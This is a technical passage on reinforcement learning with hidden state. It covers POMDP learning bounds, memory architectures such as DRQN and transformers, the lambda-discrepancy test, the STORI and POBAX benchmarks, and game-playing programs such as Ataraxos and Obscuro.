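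These results concern computing time, but an agent that has to learn the environment from experience also faces a problem that more computing power would not solve. In the worst case, the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with the length of an episode. For example, a lock with ten buttons might open after the right sequence of ten presses. If a display shows how many presses have been correct so far, the agent needs at most ten tries for each position, or 100 attempts in all. Without the display, it may have to try all ten billion sequences. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, trace the standard proof of this exponential growth to locks of this kind.

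With a fully visible state, the growth is much slower. For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, Steier (2025), in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the best return as roughly

S · A · H³ / ε²

leaving out constants and logarithms. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies this by eight. Doubling the code of the lock without a display from ten presses to twenty multiplies the number of sequences by ten billion.

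These are all worst-case results, and many practical problems are milder. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable tasks. Q-learning often finds poor memoryless policies because it relies heavily on the Markov property. But according to the same paper, Loch and Singh showed that methods that give more weight to the total reward often perform very well.

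### Observations that reveal enough

The lock without a display is hard to learn because its observations contain no information at all until the end. Liu and colleagues asked what happens if a problem excludes such cases. Write O for the table that gives the probability of each observation in each state. A POMDP is *weakly revealing* if there is a number α above zero such that, at every step,

‖O x‖ ≥ α ‖x‖ for every vector x

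The vertical bars denote the size of a vector. If x is the difference between two beliefs, O x is the difference between the observations they predict. The condition therefore requires any two different beliefs to predict noticeably different observations, and α sets how noticeable the difference must be.

Suppose a growl came at every step of the Tiger problem. The left growl has a probability of 0.85 when the tiger is on the left and 0.15 when it is on the right. In this small case, α equals the difference, 0.7. If hearing were only 65% reliable, α would fall to 0.3. At 50%, α would be zero, and no amount of listening would help.

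The heated room fails this test because a reading of 18 is equally likely with the window open or shut. It passes a weaker version that uses the next few observations together, because the reading after ten minutes of heating shows whether the window is open. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (2020) introduced the single-step condition, which can hold only if there are at least as many possible observations as states. Liu and colleagues extended it to several steps, which lets it cover problems with more states than observations.

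"When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?" proves that an agent can learn any weakly revealing POMDP from a polynomial number of episodes. The algorithm keeps every model of the environment that explains past episodes nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It then picks the model that allows the highest return and follows that model's best policy. If the policy does poorly, the new episodes show that the model was wrong.

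The algorithm's main drawback is computing time, because it has to solve a planning problem in every round, and planning is still PSPACE-complete in general. Liu and colleagues cite a faster planning method by Golowich and others that works under a nearly identical condition, but only if the agent already has the model.

Learning with hidden state still takes many episodes in this class. For problems that reveal the state in a single step, Chen and colleagues give the best known guarantee as about S²OA / (α²ε²) episodes, where O is now the number of possible observations, and they prove that the factor 1/α² is unavoidable. Reducing the reliability of the growls from 85% to 65% therefore raises the number of episodes in the guarantee by a factor of about five. If the agent needs m observations in a row to identify the state, the number of episodes also grows at least as fast as A to the power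 m − 1. With ten actions, a state that takes four steps to identify can require a thousand times as many episodes as one that is revealed immediately. The theory is therefore more encouraging about hidden variables that soon affect what the agent observes than about those that take a long time to do so.

Another helpful condition is that the POMDP is *decodable*, meaning that the last few observations and actions determine the state exactly, as four frames roughly do in Pong. Liu and colleagues also discuss problems in which one of several environments is chosen at random at the start of each episode and the agent is never told which. The heated room is one of these, since someone sets the window in the morning. Such problems are still hard in the worst case, although this room is easy.

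Ryabchenko and Mou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, study agents whose actions affect what they observe. Each action has its own probability of revealing the complete state, and otherwise the agent sees nothing. Their example is a clinician choosing between an invasive test, which is accurate but risky, and a safer one that reveals less. Between observations, the agent can infer the current state only from the last state it saw and its actions since then. Assuming also that transitions and rewards are linear in known features, their algorithm learns at the best known rate for fully visible problems of that kind. But they measure it against the best policy with the same limited view, so a patient may still do worse than under a doctor who could see everything.

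### Atari games with parts removed

The STORI benchmark tests how hidden variables affect current learning programs. Barsainyan and colleagues distinguish information that is in the picture but hard to extract from information that is missing altogether. A better neural network can help with the first kind, but the second has to be inferred from the history. The researchers altered four Atari games by covering parts of the screen or changing the game's memory just before it drew the picture.

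The experiments tested DreamerV3 and STORM, two programs that learn a model of the game, use it to improve their policies, and can draw on earlier frames. Each program trained from scratch on every version for 100,000 steps, about two hours of play, and then played 100 episodes. The table gives average scores over three training runs, with the spread after the ±. It also includes a version in which the whole screen stays visible but the game replaces 30% of the agent's actions with random ones.

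| Game and change | DreamerV3 | STORM |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, unchanged | 60.7 ± 41.9 | 24.2 ± 3.6 |
| Ball visible only in one zone between blocks and paddle | 10.7 ± 0.4 | 12.1 ± 0.9 |
| Left half of the screen hidden 75% of the time | 3.6 ± 1.4 | 6.5 ± 2.5 |
| Only a random circle of the screen visible | 1.9 ± 0.5 | 4.0 ± 1.4 |
| Nothing hidden, 30% random actions | 8.7 ± 0.3 | 9.2 ± 1.7 |
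| Boxing, unchanged | 84.2 ± 1.7 | 86.2 ± 11.3 |
| Score and clock hidden | 86.9 ± 1.3 | 85.2 ± 11.8 |
| Right half of the screen hidden 75% of the time | 61.7 ± 17.7 | 45.4 ± 26.6 |
| Opponent hidden 70% of the time | 56.5 ± 18.5 | 52.7 ± 25.7 |
| Nothing hidden, 30% random actions | 39.3 ± 6.8 | 29.5 ± 15.4 |

In Breakout, the player must move a paddle under a falling ball and loses the ball after a single miss. Hiding the ball for most of its flight halved STORM's score. DreamerV3's drop looks larger, but its scores on the unchanged game varied so much between runs that the size of the drop is uncertain. Losing track of the opponent in Boxing does less harm, because the player can retreat and try again. Hiding the score and the clock made no clear difference, so the harm depends on whether the hidden variable matters for the next decision.

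When the right half of the boxing ring kept disappearing, the programs learned to keep the opponent in the visible half. Like the agent in the Tiger problem, they acted to gather information, but they did so by changing the state so that it stayed easy to observe.

Random actions hurt performance in Boxing more than any of the hidden variables did, and in Breakout they hurt it about as much as hiding the ball. Barsainyan and colleagues warn that different kinds of disturbance are hard to compare because there is no common scale for their severity. Still, the results don't support treating missing information as the only source of difficulty in an environment.

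Results in the other two games were less consistent. In Gopher, where a farmer protects carrots from a burrowing animal, hiding the tunnels cut DreamerV3's score from 3,235 to 1,521 and STORM's from 3,812 to 936. In BankHeist, where the player robs banks in a maze of city streets, the game hid the city blocks in 75% of frames. STORM's score fell from 1,016 to 43, while DreamerV3's rose from 562 to 850, though this increase was within the very large spread of its scores. DreamerV3 had learned to stay near the city gates, rob the closest banks and leave for the next city, so it rarely needed to see the streets.

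Barsainyan and colleagues also tested how well the two learned models predicted the next frame in BankHeist, starting from a picture with or without the city blocks. They conclude that DreamerV3's model depends heavily on a clear first picture. That conclusion rests on six test cases, one of which accounts for almost all of the difference. STORM's model did better from the obscured picture in five of the six, which is hard to explain and suggests that the test is too small to support a firm conclusion.

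The game scores are also limited, because three runs of two hours each are little training by Atari standards and nobody has calculated the best possible score with the ball or the opponent hidden. Some of the lost points may be impossible for any policy to recover, while others may only require a program that makes better use of what it has already seen.

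## Memory as a substitute for seeing the state

In the heated room, an agent can tell whether the window is open from two readings and the heater setting between them. So from its second decision of the day, an agent that remembers one step has the same information as an agent with a window sensor.

It has to remember the heater setting as well as the readings, because 20 followed by 20 can mean an open window with the heater on or a shut window with the heater off. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, make the same point about neural networks. The belief update uses the last action as well as the last observation, so a network that takes its place should receive both. One could object that an agent with a fixed policy can work out its past actions from its past observations. Zhu and colleagues accept this in principle, but training usually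 cuts the history into short pieces, which may not contain enough to reconstruct the actions. (Remembered actions also help with some kinds of delay.)

### What each kind of memory keeps

Frame stacking, which DQN used on Atari games, treats the last few observations as the state. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) lists it with recurrent networks as a common answer to partial observability. The agent doesn't have to learn what to store, but it loses everything older than the stack. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of small video games for testing memory and separates tasks by how far back the relevant information lies. In Breakout with a disappearing ball, a fixed number of recent frames is enough. In Battleship, where the player fires at hidden ships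 on a grid, every earlier shot matters, so no fixed stack is long enough for boards of every size.

**Recurrent networks** carry a list of numbers, the memory vector h, from one step to the next:

hₜ = f(oₜ, aₜ₋₁, hₜ₋₁)

The function f combines the new observation o, the last action a and the old vector into a new vector, which the policy uses to choose an action. The vector stays the same size however long the episode lasts, so the network has to learn what to keep. Training takes a lot of computation because it has to trace each error back through all the earlier updates. Researchers therefore usually trace errors back only a limited number of steps, which makes it hard for the network to learn connections between events that are further apart.

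Transformers, the networks behind current language models, keep a window of past observations and calculate how much weight to give each one in the current decision, so an early observation doesn't have to survive hundreds of updates to a memory vector. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* using a T-maze, a corridor where a signal at the start shows which way to turn at the end. Transformers could still use the signal 1,500 steps later. However, they were no better than recurrent networks at working out which early action had led to a later reward, and they needed a lot of data even for tasks that required only short memory.

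Recalling one signal is easier for a transformer than tracking something that changes. Suppose each pull on a cord switches a lamp on or off, and the agent hears the pulls but can't see the lamp. A recurrent network needs only one number that flips at every pull. A transformer has to work out from the whole window whether the number of pulls is odd or even. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses a theorem that limits the effect of any one past input to an amount proportional to 1/n in a history of length n. One extra pull reverses the correct answer, but in a long history it barely changes the transformer's output.

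Lu and colleagues conclude that transformers can't solve such problems in general, even with massive data. That is a little too strong as a practical warning, because their argument concerns histories of unlimited length and assumes that the policy responds smoothly to the network's output. A policy that always picks the action with the highest value could still react to a tiny difference in that output. Lu and colleagues recommend the linear recurrent unit (LRU), a simplified recurrent network that retains old information better than earlier designs. Wang and colleagues compared seven memory designs and found that the LRU had the highest average return, although they expect the ranking to change with the settings.

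**Explicit belief models** compute the belief update and pass the resulting probabilities to the policy. Zhu and colleagues describe a 2015 version of DQN that works this way. This approach needs the correct probabilities for every transition and observation, which are rarely available outside small problems and simulators. The number of states is another obstacle. A 10 × 10 game of Battleship has about 2¹⁰⁰ states, not counting the possible positions of the ships. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) cites evidence that a well-implemented recurrent network can outperform methods designed for particular kinds of hidden information, which helps explain why most recent work lets the network learn its own summary.

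### DRQN and Flickering Pong

Hausknecht and Stone tested a recurrent version of DQN, called DRQN (Deep Recurrent Q-Network), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*. They replaced only one layer of DQN with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent layer with learned controls over what it stores and discards. DRQN receives one frame at a time.

Hausknecht and Stone needed a game in which memory would help, but they found that none of the 49 original DQN games was still partially observable when the player could see the last four frames. Blackjack would have qualified because the dealer has a hidden card, but the emulator didn't support it. So they created Flickering Pong, in which each frame is blank with probability 0.5. A player needs at least two visible frames to estimate the ball's velocity. A stack of four frames contains fewer than two visible ones about 31%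 of the time, compared with about 1% for a stack of ten.

In Flickering Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, DRQN averaged 12.1 points and DQN averaged −9.9. The comparison was fair in that both could use the same screens, since DRQN trained on ten-step sequences and DQN received ten stacked frames. Individual units in DRQN's recurrent layer learned to respond to events that a single frame can't show, such as the ball bouncing off a paddle.

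Pong turned out to be an exception. The table gives average scores for policies trained and tested on the normal games, and for policies trained and tested on flickering versions:

| Game | DRQN, normal | DQN, normal | DRQN, flickering | DQN, flickering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,020 | 1,070 | 1,032 | 1,010 |
| Beam Rider | 3,269 | 6,923 | 618 | 1,686 |
| Bowling | 62 | 72 | 65.5 | 57.3 |
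| Centipede | 3,534 | 3,653 | 4,319 | 5,268 |
| Chopper Command | 2,070 | 1,460 | 1,330 | 1,450 |
| Double Dunk | −2 | −10 | −14 | −16.2 |
| Frostbite | 2,875 | 519 | 414 | 436 |
| Ice Hockey | −4.4 | −3.5 | −5.4 | −4.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,048 | 2,363 | 1,739 | 1,824 |
| Pong | – | – | 12.1 | −9.9 |

Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrence has no systematic advantage over stacked frames. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between moving ice floes, DRQN scored more than five times as much as DQN on the normal game, which four frames reveal completely, but slightly less than DQN on the flickering version. If memory helped by recovering hidden information, DRQN's advantage should have been larger on the flickering version. In Beam Rider, DQN scored about twice as much as DRQN with every frame visible.

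Some of the score differences between DQN and DRQN may have little to do with memory. Hausknecht and Stone's own copy of DQN scored 1,460 in Chopper Command, while the original DQN had scored 6,687. That gap is much bigger than the one between their DQN and DRQN.

They also took policies trained on the normal games and made the screen flicker only in the test. Both programs lost much of their score, but DRQN kept a larger share at every level of flickering. In the opposite test, DRQN trained on Flickering Pong and then played with more frames visible, and its score rose to nearly perfect when it received all of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) summarises DRQN as matching DQN and being more robust to partial observability. The tests that added flickering after training support this, but the training results in the table mostly don't.

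Zhu and colleagues then added past actions to DRQN's input. This made no clear difference when every frame was visible. When half the frames were blank, the average score rose from 674 to 2,003 in Frostbite, close to the normal level, and from 1.6 to 7 in Pong. The Pong result is hard to interpret because the gain is smaller than the difference between two teams' versions of DRQN. Zhu and colleagues' version scored 1.6 without past actions, while Hausknecht and Stone reported 12.1 for the same kind of game.

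### Detecting missing state

Hausknecht and Stone examined the games to judge whether four frames were enough. Outside a game, a designer may not know what the observations leave out. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that uses only the agent's own observations, actions and rewards. It compares value estimates that rely on the Markov property with estimates that do not.

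The comparison uses a standard family of methods called TD(λ), short for temporal-difference learning. To estimate a value, the agent can add up the next n rewards and then use its current estimate V for whatever it observes after that:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(oₜ₊ₙ)

TD(λ) averages these sums over all n, with weights (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. When λ is 0, only the one-step sum counts, so the result depends heavily on V. When λ is 1, the agent uses the complete return and doesn't need V.

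Suppose the signal in a T-maze is blue or red with equal probability. Going up at the junction earns a point after blue, and going down earns one after red. A memoryless policy goes up two times in three, whatever the signal. Averaging complete returns gives the correct values, 2/3 for blue and 1/3 for red. The one-step method makes the error that Singh and colleagues described: it learns a single value of 1/2 for the junction and passes it back to both signals, so each estimate is off by 1/6. If the junction still showed the colour, the two methods would agree.

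The *λ-discrepancy* is the size of this difference across all observations and actions:

Λ = ‖Q^λ₁ − Q^λ₂‖

Allen and colleagues prove that the lambda discrepancy, the difference between a policy's value estimates from temporal-difference learning and from Monte Carlo returns, is zero in every MDP. If any policy produces a discrepancy in a given environment, almost every policy does, except those for which the two estimates happen to match exactly. In the T-maze, where the correct turn depends on a cue seen only at the start, both estimates are 1/2 for a policy that turns up exactly half the time. Even a slight preference for one direction makes them differ, which shows that the observations leave out information.

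The test can miss hidden state. In a maze that Allen and colleagues call Parity Check, the agent sees two colours one after the other, and turning up is correct only if the colours belong to the same family. Neither colour alone indicates the right direction. Every observation has an average return of zero under both methods, so the discrepancy is zero for every policy. Allen and colleagues think such cases are rare, and adding one random bit of memory nearly always breaks the symmetry.

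A discrepancy shows that something is missing but not what. Allen and colleagues trained a recurrent network with two value estimates that used different λ, and penalised the squared difference between them. This encourages the network to store information that makes the estimates agree. They added the penalty to recurrent PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used learning algorithm, and it beat the ordinary recurrent version on all four large problems they tested, with 30 runs each. One problem was a large version of RockSample, in which a rover has to check rocks with an unreliable sensor and collect the good ones. Ordinary PPO, with or without memory, learned to leave at once for a safe 10 points and never improved on that.

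### When memory helps for another reason

A memory network can raise the score without recovering any hidden state, as Frostbite suggests. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in a popular test with simulated walking robots. The test hides either the positions or the velocities of the robot's joints. More often than not, a recurrent agent given only part of this information beat a memoryless agent given all of it. The full state already contained everything the memory could recover, so the recurrent agent must have had some other advantage, such as being easier to train on these tasks.

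POBAX is a benchmark of tasks that are *memory improvable*. A task qualifies if an agent with more information about the state outperforms one with less when the algorithm, network size and other settings are about the same. The gap between them shows how much the second agent could gain from a good memory.

Battleship shows why the choice of comparison matters when evaluating an agent's memory. At the lowest level of information, the agent observes only whether its last shot hit. At the next, it has a chart of all its hits and misses, which is a perfect memory. At the highest, it can also see the ships. An agent that learns to remember should be able to match the one with the chart, but it can't be expected to match the one that sees the ships, because past shots don't reveal the ships' exact positions until the agent has hit them.

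Tao and colleagues sort partial observability into eight overlapping categories and choose tasks from five of them:

| Category | Example | In POBAX |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy state features | A pole-balancing task with random errors in the measurements | No |
| Visual occlusion | Part of a robot's body blocks the view of another part | Yes |
| Object uncertainty and tracking | A rock whose quality the rover has to check and remember | Yes |
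| Spatial uncertainty | A maze in which the agent doesn't know its own position | Yes |
| Moment features | Joint velocities without positions | Yes |
| Unknown opposition | An opponent with an unknown policy | No |
| Episode nonstationarity | A goal that moves to a new place in every episode | Yes |
| Needle in a haystack | Repeating a shuffled deck of 52 cards backwards | No |

They left out noisy measurements because memoryless agents often do well on them already. They also left out the card task, which tests only how long an agent can remember, and unknown opponents, which have their own benchmarks.

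The experiments compared recurrent PPO, recurrent PPO with the λ-discrepancy penalty, and PPO with Transformer-XL, a transformer that also stores results from earlier windows. Each ran 30 times per task. All three did better than the agent with only the current observation and worse than the agent with more information, so memory only partly made up for the missing state. A third maze was so difficult that Tao and colleagues excluded it. The agent sees only the six squares in front of it and gets no reward until it reaches the goal, so it has to find the goal by chance before it can learn what to remember.

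These results call for caution for two reasons. First, for RockSample and the two walking tasks, the agent with more information also used a recurrent network, because it performed better that way. This makes the comparison with recurrent PPO fairer, but the memoryless agent at the bottom then differs from the better-informed agent in its network as well as its information. Second, in five of the eleven tasks, the best published settings used the same λ for both value estimates, which makes the λ-discrepancy zero by definition. Any benefit in those tasks must have come from something else, perhaps training two value networks to agree. In Allen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the best values of λ were far apart, as the theory predicts.

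Wang and colleagues separate these effects by giving every game a fully visible twin with the same rules and screen format. They measure how much a memory network loses when part of the state disappears (the *observability gap*) and how much adding the memory changes the score when nothing is hidden (the *memory bias*). By these definitions,

score with hidden state = memoryless score with full state + memory bias − observability gap

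Two of the networks tested had almost the same average score with hidden state, 0.469 and 0.471 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first lost 0.090 less from the hidden information, but its memory lowered the score in the fully visible games by 0.091 more. These differences nearly cancel, so the average score doesn't show them. All seven designs had a negative memory bias, so memory made learning harder in these games, whereas it seemed to make learning easier in the walking tasks. Larger memory vectors tended to reduce the loss from hidden information, while too many recurrent layers made the memory bias worse.

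*Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) compared agents with full and partial information about a simulated cancer patient. A recurrent agent scored 388.8 when it observed everything and 380.4 when its observations were incomplete and noisy, a loss of about 2%. Memoryless agents did nearly as well as the recurrent agent with full information but much worse without it, and their results varied much more between training runs. In this simulation, memory seems to have compensated for the missing information.

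### Unreliable memories

A learned memory can also store irrelevant information. In a fully visible game, the value of a position depends only on the current screen, so earlier frames should not affect a network's estimate of it. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each earlier frame affected value estimates in such games, and found that frames from the first two thirds of an episode had a substantial influence in every network design.

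Recurrent memory can make a policy fragile. When Wang and colleagues added noise to one past frame, the policy could choose different actions long afterwards. Shuffling the first few frames had similar effects, even though each frame was normal on its own. A policy that sees only the last four frames would drop the noisy one after four steps, but a recurrent network may carry its effects forward indefinitely. The experiments covered only agents that learn directly from pixels without a model of the game, so they don't show whether DreamerV3 or language models have the same weakness.

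### What the past doesn't contain

Even a perfect memory can only hold information that has reached the agent. In POBAX's version of Battleship, four ships cover 14 of the 100 squares. Before the first shot, the agent has nothing to remember, so a random shot has a 14% chance of hitting, while an agent that could see the ships would always hit.

The agent's behaviour also determines what it can remember. In RockSample, a rover that exits immediately never uses its sensor, so a better memory would not help unless the rover also learned to check the rocks. A robot can infer a heavy load from how its joints respond, but only after it has started to move. If a hidden variable affects the final reward but no earlier observation, a longer memory would not help the agent infer the variable's value in the current episode, because its history holds no evidence of it.

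## Games with hidden information and how they were mastered

A card game is harder than the Tiger problem because the opponent can watch how the player bets and adjust, whereas the tiger stays where it is however the agent listens. Programs struggled for years at poker and at board games with concealed pieces, but they have now beaten the best human players at several such games, including Stratego, where a player starts without knowing the identity of any of the opponent's 40 pieces. This suggests that hidden information is not what separates games from reality.

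### Why hidden pieces are harder than a visible board

In a game with hidden cards, the value of a move depends partly on what the player would have done with other hands, whereas in chess it depends only on the position the move leads to. Suppose a player is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and the pot contains 2 chips. The player can bet 2 more. If the opponent folds, the player takes the pot. If the opponent matches the bet, a strong hand wins 4 chips and a weak one loses 2. If the player doesn't bet, a weak hand earns nothing.

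A player who bets only on strong hands reveals them by betting, so the opponent folds every time and the bet earns 2 chips. If the player bets on every hand, the opponent does better by matching the bet, and the same bet on the same strong hand earns 4 chips. The value of the bet therefore depends on what the player would have done with a weak hand. Each strategy earns an average of 1 chip per hand. Betting on all the strong hands and a random half of the weak ones earns an average of 1.5, whatever the opponent does.

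In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) explain that when information is hidden, what a move reveals depends on how often the player would have made it with other hidden pieces or cards. A program therefore can't work out the best move for one set of pieces or cards in isolation.

A player can have a correct belief about an opponent's strategy and still choose a strategy that the opponent can exploit. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows this with a coin game. Two players secretly choose heads or tails. The first wins 1 point from the second if both choose heads, 2 points if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. The best strategy for both is to choose heads two times in three. If the first player treats this as a fixed fact about the opponent, heads and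 tails are both worth 2/3 of a point on average, so always choosing tails looks as good as any other strategy. But an opponent who notices will switch to heads, and the first player will stop scoring. Choosing heads two times in three wins the first player an average of 2/3 of a point against any opponent.

Poker programs were the first to overcome the problem of hidden information at the top level, with Libratus beating four leading players in 2017 and Pluribus later winning at six-player tables (Clubic, *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, 2026). The most successful methods of that period needed more computation as the amount of hidden information grew. A Texas hold'em player can hold only 1,326 hands, while each side in Stratego can arrange its pieces in more than 10³³ ways.

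### Ataraxos

Stratego players set up their pieces in secret and then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and the weaker one usually leaves the board. Capturing the enemy Flag wins the game.

Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) announced in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* that DeepMind's program DeepNash had mastered the game. DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on a Stratego website, but Sokota and colleagues, who built a later rival program, report that most strong players had left the site by then. They also report that DeepNash won 19 and lost 9 demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, and that most of its highest-ranked opponents beat it. The two programs cannot play each other because, according to what DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues, DeepNash's code no longer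 works.

The program Ataraxos learns by self-play. One neural network arranges the pieces, and another chooses moves and predicts the result. Self-play is less stable in games with hidden information than in chess. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that favours rock trains its copy to favour paper, which then trains the program to favour scissors, and the two can keep cycling through the same strategies without improving.

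Ataraxos damps these cycles with *regularisation*, here a term in the training objective that keeps the policy from straying too far from random play. Training starts with strong regularisation and large policy updates, and reduces both together. Early on, the large updates bring quick progress, while the regularisation keeps them from setting off the cycles. Later, weaker regularisation lets the policy become more precise, and smaller updates keep it stable. When Sokota and colleagues weakened the regularisation too slowly, the program's play stayed underdeveloped. When they weakened it too fast, the program improved rapidly, but then its play lost most of its randomness, it could learn little more, and it was often easy to exploit.

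After self-play, Ataraxos trains a belief network on games between copies of the finished policy. The network's input is what one player can see, and its training target is the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces, which the game software records. These identities are *privileged information*, meaning state available during training but not during play. The network predicts them one at a time, each based on its earlier predictions, so it can generate complete arrangements of the opponent's pieces in proportion to how likely they are.

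AlphaZero's search starts from the position on the board. Ataraxos doesn't know the full position, so before each move it draws a collection of possible ones from the belief network. It tries each candidate move in these positions, lets the move network play on for both sides for up to 40 moves, and averages the predicted results. It then treats these averages as one more round of training for the current decision, and chooses the policy π that maximises

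Σₐ π(a) · Q(a) − 0.02 · D(π, π_network) − 0.002 · D(π, π_random)

Q(a) is the average result for move a, and D measures how much two policies differ. Suppose the network and the random policy both give two moves equal probability, and the search rates one of them 0.02 higher. Ataraxos then plays the higher-rated move about 71% of the time. Without the middle term, it would do so more than 99.9% of the time, even though such a small difference may be an error.

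Sokota and colleagues measured what each part contributes, using Elo ratings, on which a lead of 70 points corresponds to a score of about 60%:

| How the program chooses its move | Elo |
|---|---|
| Directly from the move network, without search | 2,095 |
| Search, with beliefs that assume the opponent moves at random | 2,148 |
| Search, with the learned belief network | 2,218 |
| Same, without the penalty for departing from the move network | 1,733 |

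Search without that penalty is much worse than no search, because it exploits quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share. The belief network seems to help, although the uncertainty ranges of the second and third rows overlap slightly. Kubicek and colleagues point out that a single cautious update limits both the damage search can do and what the program can gain from it.

In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at that year's world championship.

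A full training run costs less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. Training took 163 million games, which would last more than 9,000 years if played one after another at half an hour each. The low cost therefore depends on a simulator that plays Stratego extremely fast.

The same design works for other kinds of hidden information. In Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, teams made up entirely of copies of Ataraxos reached the maximum score in 58% to 90% of games, depending on the number of players. The games didn't test how well Ataraxos would cooperate with people.

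### Fog of War chess and Generals.io

Two other programs reached top-level play using different methods. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program built for this game. Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with its observations, usually up to a million.

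Besides listing the possible positions, a player has to consider the opponent's list, because each player's best move depends on what the other considers possible. Earlier methods follow this chain of reasoning ("I think that you think that …") to its end. The chain covers about 1.6 million combinations of cards in two-player Texas hold'em, but it can cover 10¹⁸ positions in Fog of War chess. Obscuro shortens it by ignoring a position once it can deduce that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled that position out. This can in theory discard something relevant, but it works well in practice.

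For each move, Obscuro picks at most a few hundred positions from its list and builds a tree of possible continuations. It computes an approximate *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and then extends the tree where those strategies are likely to lead. The chess program Stockfish evaluates the ends of the branches as if both players could see the whole board. Obscuro beat the top-ranked human 16–4 and won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength.

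Much of the strength of Zhang and Sandholm's program comes from Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine that it uses to evaluate positions. When they replaced Stockfish's evaluation with a simple count of pieces and visible squares, the original version scored 82% against the weakened one. The weakened version still narrowly beat the previous best program for the game. Zhang and Sandholm expect their approach to need changes for games that have no fully visible counterpart or too many possible positions to list.

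Generals.io is an online war game in which two players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's base, called the general. Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them, plus a scoreboard with each side's total land and army. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a policy trained by self-play with no search, no belief network and a reward only for winning or losing. Its input includes a summary of earlier observations and the recent history of the opponent's totals. Because an untrained policy almost never finds the enemy general, training began with the two generals a few steps apart and gradually increased the distance.

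After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The second result comes from only 50 games, but the agent also finished first in all ten weekly rankings during its two months online. Some of its advantage may come from speed, since a turn lasts half a second and a program can act on every turn.

Straka and colleagues also looked for signs that the network had learned where the enemy general was likely to be. They divided the map into 64 patches and recorded which patch one part of the network, an attention head, gave the most weight. After first contact with the enemy, but before the general was visible, that patch contained the general on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. The network wasn't trained to predict the location, so it seems to have learned something like a belief about it because this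 helped it win. Straka and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that the policy relies on this attention head.

### What the programs needed

These results show that hidden information alone does not separate games from reality. A more careful claim is that the programs succeeded because they had exact rules, a fast simulator and the true hidden state as a training label. The evidence from the three programs is stronger for some parts of this claim than for others.

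The label is the weakest part, since only Ataraxos used one and it can play well without it. In Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side, the belief network wasn't ready when the matches began. The policy alone won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, though it beat the first-ranked player by only 26 to 21, with 3 draws. A fast simulator was essential for Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent, but Obscuro did no training of its own and runs on consumer hardware.

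All three depended on exact rules. Obscuro needs them to list the possible positions. The other two trained in simulators that had to contain the hidden pieces and armies in order to decide who won a battle. The hidden state therefore shapes every result that the policy learns from, even when it never serves as a label.

Sokota and colleagues conclude only that practical AI is within reach for many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". One of them, Gabriele Farina, adds in RMF24's *Rywale bez szans. Sztuczna inteligencja ograła najlepszych w kolejnej grze strategicznej* that people must be able to judge what such a system bases its decisions on before anyone uses it, and that this is still a long way off.

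Even among games, the record is less clear where people have to communicate. According to Clubic, the program that beat bridge champions in 2022 played a version without bidding, when partners exchange information about their cards. Meta's Cicero reached the top 10% of players in an online Diplomacy league, which its creator described as human-level play. A likely reason is that the rules of Diplomacy don't specify how a person will respond to an offer, so a simulator of the game leaves out much of what decides who wins.

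### Hidden variables that nobody has listed

In Stratego, a player can't see the type of a concealed enemy piece, but the rules narrow the possibilities. Each player starts with 40 pieces and a known number of each type, so a player who has seen all the enemy Bombs but one knows that exactly one is left. Movement also gives information about type: a piece that has moved can't be a Bomb, and one that crosses several squares at once must be a Scout.

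Sokota and colleagues define hidden information as something that one agent knows and another doesn't. This covers cards, concealed pieces and a negotiator's lowest acceptable price, but not a variable that no participant has thought of. A belief can't account for such a variable either, because it assigns probability only to the states it already includes.

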